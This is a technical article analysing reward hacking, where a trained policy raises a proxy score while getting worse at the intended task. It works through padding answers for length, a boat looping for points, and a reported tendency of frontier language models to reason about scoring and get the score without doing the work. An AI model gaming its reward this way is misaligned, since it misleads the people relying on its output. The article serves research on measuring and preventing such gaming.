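# Flat directions of a reward function, reward hacking, and whether exploits run out

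## Proxy rewards, exploits and the two questions

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries out behaviour, receives a numerical score and shifts towards whatever scored well. The score rises or stays high while the program gets worse at the job its designers intended. A well-known early case is a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting "powerups" instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites this case and gives the first formal definition of the problem. It defines two reward functions as hackable if some change of behaviour raises the reward under one and lowers it under the other.

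The true reward is the quantity designers want to be high. They usually cannot compute it, since no program measures whether an answer was helpful, so they train on a proxy reward, a score that a computer can produce. This score can come from a test suite, a rubric, a judgment from another language model, or a network fitted to human choices. The system being trained is the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A language model's possible outputs are the replies it could write to a prompt.

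### Training against a proxy

A network fitted to human choices goes by the name of reward model, and it begins with comparisons. People see a prompt with two replies and pick the one they like better. Developers then train a network that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number r. The Bradley–Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects those numbers to the choices:

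P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the network gives reply A a score of 2.0 and reply B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) is about 0.82, so the network predicts that 82 people in a hundred would choose A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, that loss is 0.20. If the person chose B, it is 1.70, and the next training step narrows the gap between the two scores. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. The comparisons therefore leave at least an added constant in the reward undetermined.

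The next step is to train the policy. In the version used in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the policy produces several replies to the same prompt, the proxy scores each one, and the training program subtracts the average score from each. If four replies score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so the update makes the last reply more probable, with a weight of 3, and the first less probable, with a weight of 2. The cycle then repeats with new prompts, and none of these calculations use the true reward.

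The comparisons usually involve replies from the policy as it stood at the start, so there is little reason to trust the reward model on replies of a very different sort. For that reason developers often subtract a penalty for moving away. The policy then maximises

average of r − β · KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the new policy's own replies of the logarithm of new probability divided by old. It is zero if nothing has changed. If two replies each had probability one half at the start and now have 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.37. The constant β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent projects drop the penalty when the reward is a fixed rule, because it slows training and may not help, and they warn that dropping it risks reward hacking where the proxy is a reward model or a judge.

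### An exploit and a patch

Suppose that in the comparisons people mostly chose the longer answer, because among ordinary answers the longer ones tended to contain more. A reward model fitted to those choices can end up rewarding length itself. The policy then scores higher by restating the question, adding unrequested summaries and attaching a caveat to every claim, even though this padding makes its answers worse for the reader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length to illustrate how a proxy can fail outside its training data. In a footnote, Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention that they had seen this happen in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

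Padding is an exploit, meaning a change of behaviour that keeps or raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A patch is a change to the proxy or the training environment meant to stop a known exploit from being rewarded. The obvious patch for padding is to deduct a little reward for every word, but this may do little to reduce reward hacking in general. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tried a length correction in methods that train the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The correction changed the trade-off between KL and how often the policy's answers won comparisons, but the policies still overoptimised, possibly more than before.

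### Slope, curvature and flat directions

Both conjectures examined below use some geometry. We can picture the proxy reward as height on a hillside, where each position is one way the policy could behave and training moves the policy uphill. Slope is the change in height for a small step in a given direction. Curvature is how fast the slope changes with further steps in that direction.

Height stays the same along the crest of a level ridge, so the slope and curvature in that direction are both zero. The slope across the ridge is also zero at the crest, but the ground falls more and more steeply on either side, so the curvature is negative. If the whole ridge is tilted so that the crest climbs steadily to the east, the slope going east is positive and the curvature is still zero.

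In symbols, let x be the position, d a small step, g the gradient (the list of slopes along each coordinate) and H the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that records how the slope along each coordinate changes with movement along every other. Then

r(x + d) ≈ r(x) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

For example, a tilted ridge might have height 100 + 3u − 2v², where u is the distance along the crest and v is the distance to the side. On the crest, g is (3, 0) and the only nonzero entry of H is −4, for the sideways direction. A unit step along the crest raises the height by 3, all from the slope term, while a unit step sideways from the crest lowers it by 2, all from the curvature term.

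For certain directions d, multiplying by H only rescales d, so Hd = λd. The number λ is an eigenvalue, and it equals the curvature along that direction. Here the eigenvalues are 0 along the crest and −4 across it. The null space of H is the set of directions that H sends to zero, in this case the line of the crest. Removing the tilt doesn't change H or its null space, but walking along the crest then no longer increases the reward. So along a direction of zero curvature, the reward can either stay constant or climb at a steady rate, and telling which requires the gradient as well as the Hessian.

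Eigenvalues in real networks are seldom exactly zero, so researchers set a threshold. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, count a direction as flat when its eigenvalue is below a small fraction of the largest one, somewhere between a ten-millionth and a thousandth depending on the experiment. For a network with P weights the Hessian has P² entries, far too many to store, but their method needs only the products of H with chosen vectors, and its cost grows in proportion to P for each flat direction sought. Trained networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero. (The position x may stand for a reply, for the policy's weights or for a reward model's internal features, and each choice gives a different Hessian.)

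### The overoptimisation curve

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of how far a policy can optimise a proxy before doing so causes harm. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and called its output the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

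The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score with

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α governs the early gain and β the later loss. In the best-of-n formula the peak comes at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. They settled on this formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, which makes the fit a real prediction. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline set in later. In these runs the KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance. It only made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

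Random error in the proxy would not produce the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy would be real, so a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers drifting outside the range on which the proxy was trained, which is the same problem as with padding.

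Rafailov and colleagues later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the logarithm.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the effect of the amount of comparison data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the best attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M and plain log M fit about equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0%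 of the variation in peak gold score, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. Under this law, when data are the bottleneck, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, so a developer with a thousand would need about a trillion. However, the experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, with no policy training and no human labels.

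All of these curves use a model in place of the true reward, so they don't measure any gap between that model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also considered the policies of 2022 too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and advised against extrapolating to systems that could. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes recent models that can. They often reason about how their work will be scored and take several steps to get the score without doing the task.

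### Where exploits lie, and how many there are

The flatness conjecture is that the exploitable directions are those in which the proxy reward has zero curvature. If that were right, developers could compute the exploits before any policy found them. They would find the null space of the Hessian, then gather human comparisons along those directions or stop the policy from moving along them. The finiteness conjecture is that the number of exploits is limited, in which case each patch would leave fewer of them and patching would eventually end. The conjectures are linked because, if each patch removes one flat direction, there can be no more patches than flat directions. In a large network, that limit could be very high.

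Searches, though not exhaustive, found no published source that states the flatness conjecture in full, but the idea is simple enough that somebody may have written it down. Huang and colleagues come closest. They started from policies that raced properly in a toy version of the boat race and changed the weights along flat directions of the proxy reward, pushing the behaviour as far from the original as they could. In the three of ten runs that diverged most, the boat ended up stepping on and off a single tile, collecting reward without making progress. Flat directions can therefore lead to an exploit, though Huang and colleagues do not claim that exploits lie only along them.

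Other recent work describes exploits in terms of directions but doesn't relate them to curvature. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes hacking as a drift of the weight updates away from a stable, low-dimensional path. *HARVE* (2026) defines a "hacking subspace" inside a reward model, built from directions that represent known kinds of hack. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is less closely related. It observes that a proxy gives many different behaviours the same score, so a fabricated proof can score the same as a valid one.

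A list of flat directions would contain improvements and irrelevant changes as well as exploits, which is a reason to doubt the conjecture. Padding fits the conjecture, since a reward that adds a fixed amount per word has positive slope and zero curvature in the direction of length. But a reward that adds a fixed amount per correct fact is just as flat, and the designers want correct facts. Gao and colleagues also point out that a policy can change in ways "orthogonal to the reward signal", which raise neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

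Reward hacking may depend more on the slope of the reward than on its flat directions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives hackability from gradients alone. It shows that some change of policy raises one non-trivial reward and lowers another unless their gradients point the same way at every policy in an open region. Ackermann and colleagues hold that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy, which is nearly the reverse of the flatness conjecture. They leave open whether a policy can also settle in a flat region where the proxy is wrong.

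Millidge (2026) argues against the finiteness conjecture in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*. He grants that patching probably works well in the short term, but argues that longer tasks in richer environments give a policy more possible actions and more ways to collect unearned reward, while the search for exploits grows stronger every year. "We cannot realistically patch them all", he writes. He bases this on the size of the space and does not count the exploits. Counting them would require a rule for what counts as one exploit, since padding with summaries and padding with caveats could be two exploits or one.

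## What a flat direction is, and which Hessian is meant

Testing the flatness conjecture requires specifying which function is supposed to be flat, and in which variables. Work on reward models and policies involves Hessians of at least four functions, and a direction that is flat for one can be curved for another. An example with three coordinates shows most of the differences.

Suppose that three numbers describe a reply. Let x measure how far its tone is from what readers like, y how far its figures are from the correct ones, and z how many hundreds of words it has beyond the usual length. The starting policy writes replies at the origin, where all three are zero. The rewards are

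proxy = −x² + 0.5z

true = −x² − y² + 0.5z − 0.1z²

The proxy scores tone correctly. It has no term for wrong figures, perhaps because nobody compared replies that contained any. Some extra length helps readers, but the proxy rewards any amount of it.

At the origin both rewards have gradient (0, 0, 0.5), so a small step that raises the proxy also raises the true reward. Both Hessians are diagonal, with entries −2, 0, 0 for the proxy and −2, −2, −0.2 for the true reward. The null space of the proxy's Hessian is therefore the yz-plane.

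The proxy also has no slope along y. Figures that are off by 2 lower the true reward by 4 and leave the proxy unchanged, so training neither encourages nor discourages such errors. Along z, the proxy rises by 0.5 for every hundred words, without limit. The true reward peaks at z = 2.5, returns to zero at z = 5 and falls to −5 at z = 10, where the proxy is 5. (This is the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1.) A habit that combines the two directions, adding a hundred words and an error of 1, raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.6, so training can reinforce wrong figures that happen to come with longer replies.

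Subtracting one reward from the other leaves

proxy − true = y² + 0.1z²

which has no linear terms. The exploit is the curvature that the true reward has and the proxy lacks. More generally, if two rewards agree in value and slope at some point, the gap between them after a small step d is about ½ dᵀ(H_proxy − H_true)d.

Zero is not a special value in that formula. If the proxy had the term 0.5z − 0.01z² in place of 0.5z, its curvature along z would be −0.02. It would peak at z = 25, where the true reward is −50. That outcome is worse than any described two paragraphs above, even though the direction is not flat. Its curvature would be a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue, which is too large to count as nearly flat under the cut-offs that Huang and colleagues use.

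### Four functions and their Hessians

The Hessian in the example is that of a reward as a function of features, the numbers from which the reward is computed. Text is discrete, so a reward has no derivatives with respect to the text itself. The curvature of a reward over replies therefore depends on which numerical features are chosen. Reward models usually compute the final score as a weighted sum of the features in their last layer, so the score is linear in those features and has zero curvature in every direction. The same score is generally curved as a function of the features in earlier layers.

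Training changes the policy's weights, and the expected reward also has a Hessian with respect to those weights. Suppose the policy chooses between two replies that score 1 and 0, and gives the better one probability p = σ(θ), where θ is its only weight and σ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The expected reward is then p. At θ = 0 the slope is at its maximum, 0.25, and the curvature is zero. At θ = 1 the curvature is about −0.09. At θ = 10 the slope and curvature are both close to zero, because the policy already gives the better reply almost every time. Curvature over the weights can therefore be at or near zero where learning is fastest or where it is almost finished, even though this example contains no exploit.

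The loss that developers minimise when they fit a reward model to comparisons also has a Hessian, taken over the reward model's weights. Suppose they fit a proxy of the form −ax² − by² + cz − ez², where a, b, c and e are the weights. If no reply in the comparisons had wrong figures, changing b does not alter any prediction for them, so the loss is flat along b. If all the replies were of ordinary length, the loss is nearly flat along e as well. These flat directions are changes to the reward model's weights, so a policy cannot move along them. They matter for exploits indirectly, because a coefficient that the data did not determine may end up at zero, and then the reward has no curvature along the matching feature.

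### Visit counts and the angle between rewards

The remaining Hessian is the easiest to compute, because it is always zero. In reinforcement learning a program is in some state at each step and takes some action. The visit count of a state and action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. If γ is 0.9 and the policy is sure to take the action at steps 0 and 2 and at no other time, the count is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Write η for the list of all visit counts and R for the list of rewards. The expected total reward is

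J = η · R

which is linear in η. Its second derivatives are zero for every reward function, the proxy and the true reward alike. In these variables the flatness conjecture is true and useless, since the null space contains every exploit along with every improvement. The same holds for a language model that receives one score per reply, because its expected reward is the sum of each reply's probability times its score.

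Linearity also makes a safe proxy very hard to find. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policy can vary freely, even within a small region, and neither reward is constant there, then the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A proxy can rank every individual reply correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three replies have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and proxy rewards of 0, 9 and 10. A policy that gives the worst reply half the time and the best reply the other half averages 5 on both. If it switches to always giving the middle reply, its proxy reward rises to 9 and its true reward drops to 1.

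Without curvature, a good proxy differs from a bad one in its direction. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures the angle between the proxy and the true reward, after removing any part of each that no change of policy could affect. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The paper uses this angle to explain why the true reward often rises and then falls.

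The explanation depends on the limits on visit counts. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so the possible counts fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Training climbs a uniform slope inside this solid. At first the path follows the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises if its own direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. When the path reaches a face, it must turn to follow that face, and from there the true reward may fall.

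For example, let u be the probability that a policy answers factual questions correctly and v the probability that it pads its summaries, with the two kinds of prompt equally common. Let the proxy be 2u + v and the true reward 2u − v, so that their gradients are about 53 degrees apart. Starting from u = v = 0.2, the path of steepest ascent on the proxy gains two units of u for each unit of v until it reaches u = 1 and v = 0.6. This raises the proxy from 0.6 to 2.6 and the true reward from 0.2 to 1.4. Only v can then increase, and when it reaches 1, the proxy has risen to 3 and the true reward has fallen to 1. Neither reward has any curvature, but the limit at u = 1 has the same effect as the term −0.1z² in the earlier example.

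In this picture, the true reward falls along a face only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face. Here the first angle is 53 degrees and the second is 27 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path, which is why the risk grows with further optimisation.

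To see how common the pattern is, they drew pairs of random rewards and blended them to make proxies at various angles from the true reward. They then computed policies at increasing optimisation strength in grid mazes, cliff walks, branching trees and randomly generated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That rate depends on how they drew the rewards, so it can't be used to estimate how often real reward models fail. The experiments do show that the pattern is common in settings where expected reward has no curvature over visit counts.

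They also derive a rule for when to stop. If θ is an upper bound on the angle, training should end once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the steepest gain possible. In the padding example the steepest gain is √5, about 2.24, so the threshold is 0.8 times that, or 1.79. The gain along the wall is only 1, so training stops at u = 1 and v = 0.6, where the true reward peaks. In their experiments the rule always prevented the fall in true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than θ, so the rule needs a trustworthy bound. Visit counts are also hard to estimate in large environments, and the largest tested had about 500 states.

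### Cones and subspaces

A subspace is a set of directions that contains the sum of any two of its members and the reverse of each. The null space of a Hessian is always a subspace. The directions in which a policy can exploit a proxy usually don't form a subspace, because reversing an exploit normally raises the true reward. For example, adding words to a reply that is already too long raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, while cutting them does the opposite.

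Take a policy whose replies sit at x = 1, y = 1, z = 0. The slopes there are (−2, 0, 0.5) for the proxy and (−2, −2, 0.5) for the true reward. A small step in the direction (0, 1, 1), with worse figures and more words, raises the proxy at a rate of 0.5 and lowers the true reward at a rate of 1.5. In general the exploiting directions d are those with

g_proxy · d > 0 and g_true · d < 0

where g stands for the slopes of each reward. The two conditions cut out a wedge. Mathematicians call such a set a cone, since it contains every positive multiple of its members but not their reverses. The share of all directions that lie in the wedge is the angle between the two slopes divided by 360 degrees. Here the angle is about 44 degrees, so roughly one direction in eight is an exploit. At the origin the slopes agree and the wedge is empty, which is why curvature decides the matter there.

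This also affects the finiteness conjecture. The wedge has as many dimensions as the whole space, so in a space of a million dimensions it contains a million independent exploiting directions, however narrow it is. But one well-chosen restriction can empty it. If the policy at x = 1, y = 1 isn't allowed to change y, the two rewards have the same slope in every direction it can still move, so the wedge is empty at that point. Forbidding changes in x instead would leave exploits available. A developer therefore can't work out how many patches are needed by counting dimensions.

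The name "hackable subspace" is accurate where the slopes are zero. Without the term 0.5z in either reward, the origin is a peak of both. The proxy is then −x², which does not change with y or z. Any step from the origin in the plane of y and z lowers the true reward. In other cases, a zero eigenvalue guarantees a level proxy only for small steps. For example, a proxy with the term −y⁴ has zero curvature along y at the origin but falls by 16 at y = 2. Huang and colleagues allow for this by correcting the network after each step along a flat direction.

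### Flat directions that do no harm

Many flat directions in a policy's weights leave its behaviour unchanged. The simplest case is a network with two weights in sequence, a and b, whose output is ab times its input. Doubling a and halving b changes none of its outputs. The same is true of networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights going into a hidden unit and halving those going out leaves the network's output the same. A network with a million such units has a million of these directions, and none of them can be an exploit, because moving along them cannot change the reward.

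Both rewards in the example would also be flat along a fourth coordinate for British or American spelling, if readers did not care which they got.

A feature that the true reward includes and the proxy omits is harder to judge. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, no change of plan raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the pair is unhackable by their definition. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot can switch from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, which raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

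Even the unhackable case is only partly safe. The robot loses no proxy reward by skipping the kitchen, just as the policy loses none by getting its figures wrong. The proxy is also unhackable only because the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it. If the robot could act at random, it could switch from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning only the attic one time in ten and nothing the rest of the time. The proxy reward would then rise from 0 to 0.1, while the true reward would fall from 1 to 0.1.

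### When the null space depends on the coordinates

In the network with weights a and b, a harmless direction can also drop out of the null space. Let the reward be −(ab − 1)², which is highest whenever ab = 1. At a = b = 1, the slope is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues −4 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction (1, −1), in which a rises as b falls. At a = b = 2, the slope is not zero and the eigenvalues are −22 and 6. Raising a and lowering b so that ab stays fixed still changes no output, but the Hessian no longer has a flat direction because neither eigenvalue is zero.

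Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, explain that a Hessian needs an extra term, built from the first derivatives, to keep its meaning when the same network is described in different variables. At a stationary point the first derivatives are all zero, so this term vanishes. The ordinary matrix of second derivatives is then enough, and each flat direction in the old variables corresponds to one in the new. Away from stationary points, this correspondence can fail for the ordinary Hessian.

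Whether the proxy is flat along z depends on how we measure length. If we use a logarithmic scale s, with z = e^s − 1, the proxy along s is 0.5(e^s − 1), and its curvature at the origin is 0.5 instead of zero. The replies and their scores are unchanged. Changing the scale cannot remove the flatness along y, because the proxy has no slope there. Training drives the policy into an exploit along z, and for that direction the conjecture holds if length is measured in words but fails if it is measured on the logarithmic scale.

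The origin is a stationary point of the difference between the two rewards, y² + 0.1z², even though it is not one for either reward. On the logarithmic scale, the curvatures along s are 0.5 for the proxy and 0.3 for the true reward, so they still differ by 0.2, as they did along z. Wherever the slopes agree, a claim about missing curvature does not depend on the coordinates, although a claim about zero curvature can.

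At a stationary point, zero eigenvalues stay zero under a change of variables, but Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the sizes of the other eigenvalues still change, as does the product of the eigenvalues. If we measured tone in units a thousand times smaller, the eigenvalue of −2 along x would become −0.000002, and a cut-off for near-zero values might count it as flat. They propose choosing a way of measuring distance between weights, carrying it through each change of variables, and computing eigenvalues relative to it. This makes the answers consistent, but it leaves open which measure of distance to choose, and a list of nearly flat directions depends on that choice.

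### Landscapes with weak gradients

Researchers also use "flat" in a different sense, for a training landscape whose slopes are weak. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the replies a policy is likely to write. The paper measures how close the scores are by the reward variance, which is their average squared distance from their mean.

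In the two-reply policy, changing the scores from 1 and 0 to 0.51 and 0.50 reduces the slope at θ = 0 from 0.25 to 0.0025, and the curvature everywhere shrinks by the same factor of 100. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the slope over the policy's weights is at most a constant times the cube root of the variance. Higher derivatives also shrink toward zero with the variance, so the slope cannot recover quickly. The time needed for a given gain in reward therefore grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The result applies to the whole landscape and does not identify particular flat directions. It also depends on the policy, since a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's likely replies and nearly equal scores to another's.

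Their experiments show that a landscape can be flat in this sense with no misranked replies to exploit. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. One proxy ranked every pair of replies correctly but gave them scores that were closer together than the true reward's. On a common scale, its variance was 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for five learned proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own replies correctly. The true reward rose much more slowly in training on the perfectly accurate proxy than in training on the learned ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned proxy even worked better than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from the learned proxies levelled off sooner, and the true reward could then fall through reward hacking.

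By contrast, in a second set of experiments, with publicly available reward models, one model induced the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. The true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. Low variance slows the policy's progress toward both exploits and real improvements, so it doesn't indicate which of them the policy is moving toward.

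### The corrected conjecture

The conjecture needs to include the true reward as well as the proxy. Zero curvature in the proxy is dangerous in directions where the true reward curves downwards, but harmless where the true reward is flat too. If the proxy also has no slope in a direction where the true reward curves downwards, the policy can drift that way and lose true reward from the first step. If the two rewards share an upward slope there, both rise until the true reward's downward curvature outweighs its slope. If their slopes disagree, an exploit doesn't require any curvature, and the angle between the gradients is a better guide than the curvature.

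This form of the conjecture is harder to use because a developer can compute the proxy's Hessian but not the true reward's. The proxy's flat directions are therefore at most candidates to check, and people have to judge how the replies change along each one.

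## Changing behaviour while the reward stays the same

The boat race experiment by Huang and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test of the flatness conjecture. It uses a method they call Hessian Null Space Continuation, which starts from a trained network and changes its weights to find other networks that give the same outputs, or earn the same reward, in a different way.

### The algorithm

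The method needs something to hold fixed. In most of the experiments this is the network's output on a sample of inputs called the probe set. Writing f for the outputs, θ₀ for the starting weights and θ for the current ones, the loss is

L(θ) = ½ · average of ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)‖²

This loss starts at zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient there is zero and its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalues therefore correspond to the directions in which changing the weights affects the outputs least.

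The program finds these eigenvalues, keeps the directions below the flatness cut-off, and takes a small step along some combination of them. It then takes a few gradient-descent steps on L to bring the outputs back. If L still exceeds a set ceiling, the program undoes the step, halves the step size and recomputes the Hessian. Otherwise it continues from the new weights, recomputing the Hessian from time to time because the flat directions turn as the weights change.

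Left alone, such a walk wanders. To steer it, the program takes the gradient of a second quantity, such as the difference in behaviour from the starting network, and multiplies its component along each eigenvector by

1 / (1 + λ/μ)

where λ is the eigenvalue and μ is the cut-off. A component whose eigenvalue is a hundredth of the cut-off keeps 99% of its size, and one whose eigenvalue is a hundred times the cut-off keeps 1%. The boat race walks set μ at a hundred-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue.

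Huang and colleagues preserve a network's outputs rather than its task loss because training stops while the loss still has a small slope. They tested this on a network with 4,611 weights that had learned to remember three binary signals. A walk meant to preserve the task loss raised it about tenfold over 300 steps along the worst flat direction. The leftover slope contributed 100 to 1,000 times as much to this increase as the curvature did. A walk that preserved the outputs kept the task loss within 10% of its starting value.

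### Why racing and cheating tie

Leike, Martic and colleagues designed the boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) as a small copy of the video game in which a boat circled for points. The track is a ring of eight squares around a wall. A clockwise arrow marks the middle square of each side, as shown on the board in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). The agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow. The true reward is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise moves.

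A boat that moves clockwise out of a corner lands on an arrow and gains 2 points after the penalty for moving. It can then go on to the next corner or back to the previous one. Either way it loses 1 point and has an arrow one move ahead. Racing and stepping back and forth therefore both produce the scores 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. Leike and colleagues note that the two earn the same reward. Because the scores match move by move, the tie holds for any episode length and any discount factor.

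Policies can also vary continuously between racing and oscillating. Suppose the boat always moves clockwise out of a corner, but from an arrow it goes forward with probability p and back with probability 1 − p. The proxy reward averages 0.5 per move for every p. The true reward averages p per move, so it falls linearly from 1 when the boat only races (p = 1) to 0 when it only oscillates (p = 0). Neither reward has curvature along this range, but the true reward has a slope and the proxy doesn't, so this exploit comes from the difference in slope.

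### From racing to the exploit

Huang and colleagues trained ten small policies on the true reward rather than the proxy, because a policy trained on the proxy learns the exploit during training, which would leave nothing to find on the walk. All ten policies learned to race.

The walk then had to preserve the proxy return, the total proxy reward over an episode. Return isn't a differentiable function of the weights that a program can read off, so they used a standard stand-in:

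average of (new probability of the move ÷ old probability) × advantage

The average covers moves recorded in earlier episodes. A move's advantage is the discounted proxy reward from that move to the end of the episode, rescaled so that the average over all moves is zero. If a move had an advantage of 2 and the changed policy makes it half as probable, its contribution drops from 2 to 1. The stand-in is reliable only for policies close to the one that produced the recordings, so the program collected 32 new episodes every three steps. In these episodes, it picked moves at random a quarter of the time to include unusual positions in the sample.

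In all ten walks, the steering pushed the policy's moves steadily further from the original ones over 120 steps, without using the true reward. The endpoints fell into two clusters. Only the three walks that diverged most ended in the exploit, with zero net clockwise progress.

The result shows less about curvature than the method's name suggests. For a loss that is a single number, Huang and colleagues suggest penalising the squared change from its starting value. If g is the gradient of the proxy return, this penalty has the Hessian ggᵀ at the start, and its null space contains every direction perpendicular to g. The walk could change 15,684 weights, so 15,683 independent directions would be flat under this penalty. The proxy return has no slope along these directions, but its own curvature there could be anything.

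It also matters whether the ten starting policies were stationary points of the proxy. Huang and colleagues do not report proxy gradients for them, but we can partly work this out from the rules of the game. No two arrows are adjacent, so a boat can enter one at most every second move, and perfect racing already earns the highest possible proxy reward. A policy that raced perfectly would therefore be a stationary point.

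The trained policies probably still made occasional mistakes. They chose moves by probability, but the test in which they raced without error counted only each policy's most probable move. A policy that makes more mistakes at one corner than at the corner before it would earn slightly more proxy reward by stepping back to the earlier corner, so ordinary training could move it towards the exploit. If it makes more mistakes at the earlier corner, the proxy slightly favours racing instead. Without the gradients, we can't tell which behaviour the proxy favoured for each of the ten policies.

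### Flat walks without exploits

Huang and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated fly trained to find the source of an odour carried on the wind, again steering the walk towards different behaviour at the same return. Under the original policy, the fly surges upwind when it meets the odour and sweeps from side to side when it loses it. Under the alternative, the fly moves to the edge of the plume and follows it, sweeping less. The alternative's return was no lower than the original's, and the return rose early in the walk.

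They then tested both policies under conditions absent from training. With an odour plume a tenth as dense, or with noisy wind, the original never reached the source, while the alternative reached it in some episodes. When the wind turned by 45 degrees partway through, the alternative more than doubled the original's success rate. By step 20 of the walk, however, performance had collapsed in every condition, including the training one, because the walk had drifted out of the region where the reward stays level. The comparison also uses only one walk from one starting policy.

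In a simulated four-legged robot, the alternative policy moved the legs with different timing and failed in different ways, but earned about the same average return as the original. The original sometimes stood still for a whole episode. The alternative did this less often but sometimes reared up too high, which ended the episode early. Random changes to the policy that altered its actions by the same amount cut the return by more than half, so the direction of the change mattered. In the memory task, some alternative networks failed before the original as the input signals became weaker than in training.

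### How common flat directions are

For the memory network, 37% of directions count as flat if the cut-off is a ten-millionth of the largest eigenvalue, and 96% do if it is a thousandth. The eigenvalues shrink smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, without a gap that would give a natural cut-off, so any count of flat directions depends partly on the cut-off chosen.

Huang and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers of five widths on tasks with 7 to 100 categories. This time they counted a direction as flat if moving the weights by 1% of their length raised L by at most 0.05. The share of flat directions was larger in wider networks and smaller on tasks with more categories, but it was large even for the narrowest network on the hardest task. These trends also held at the other tolerances they tried. The directions the walks followed were more sharply curved in narrow networks and on hard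 tasks.

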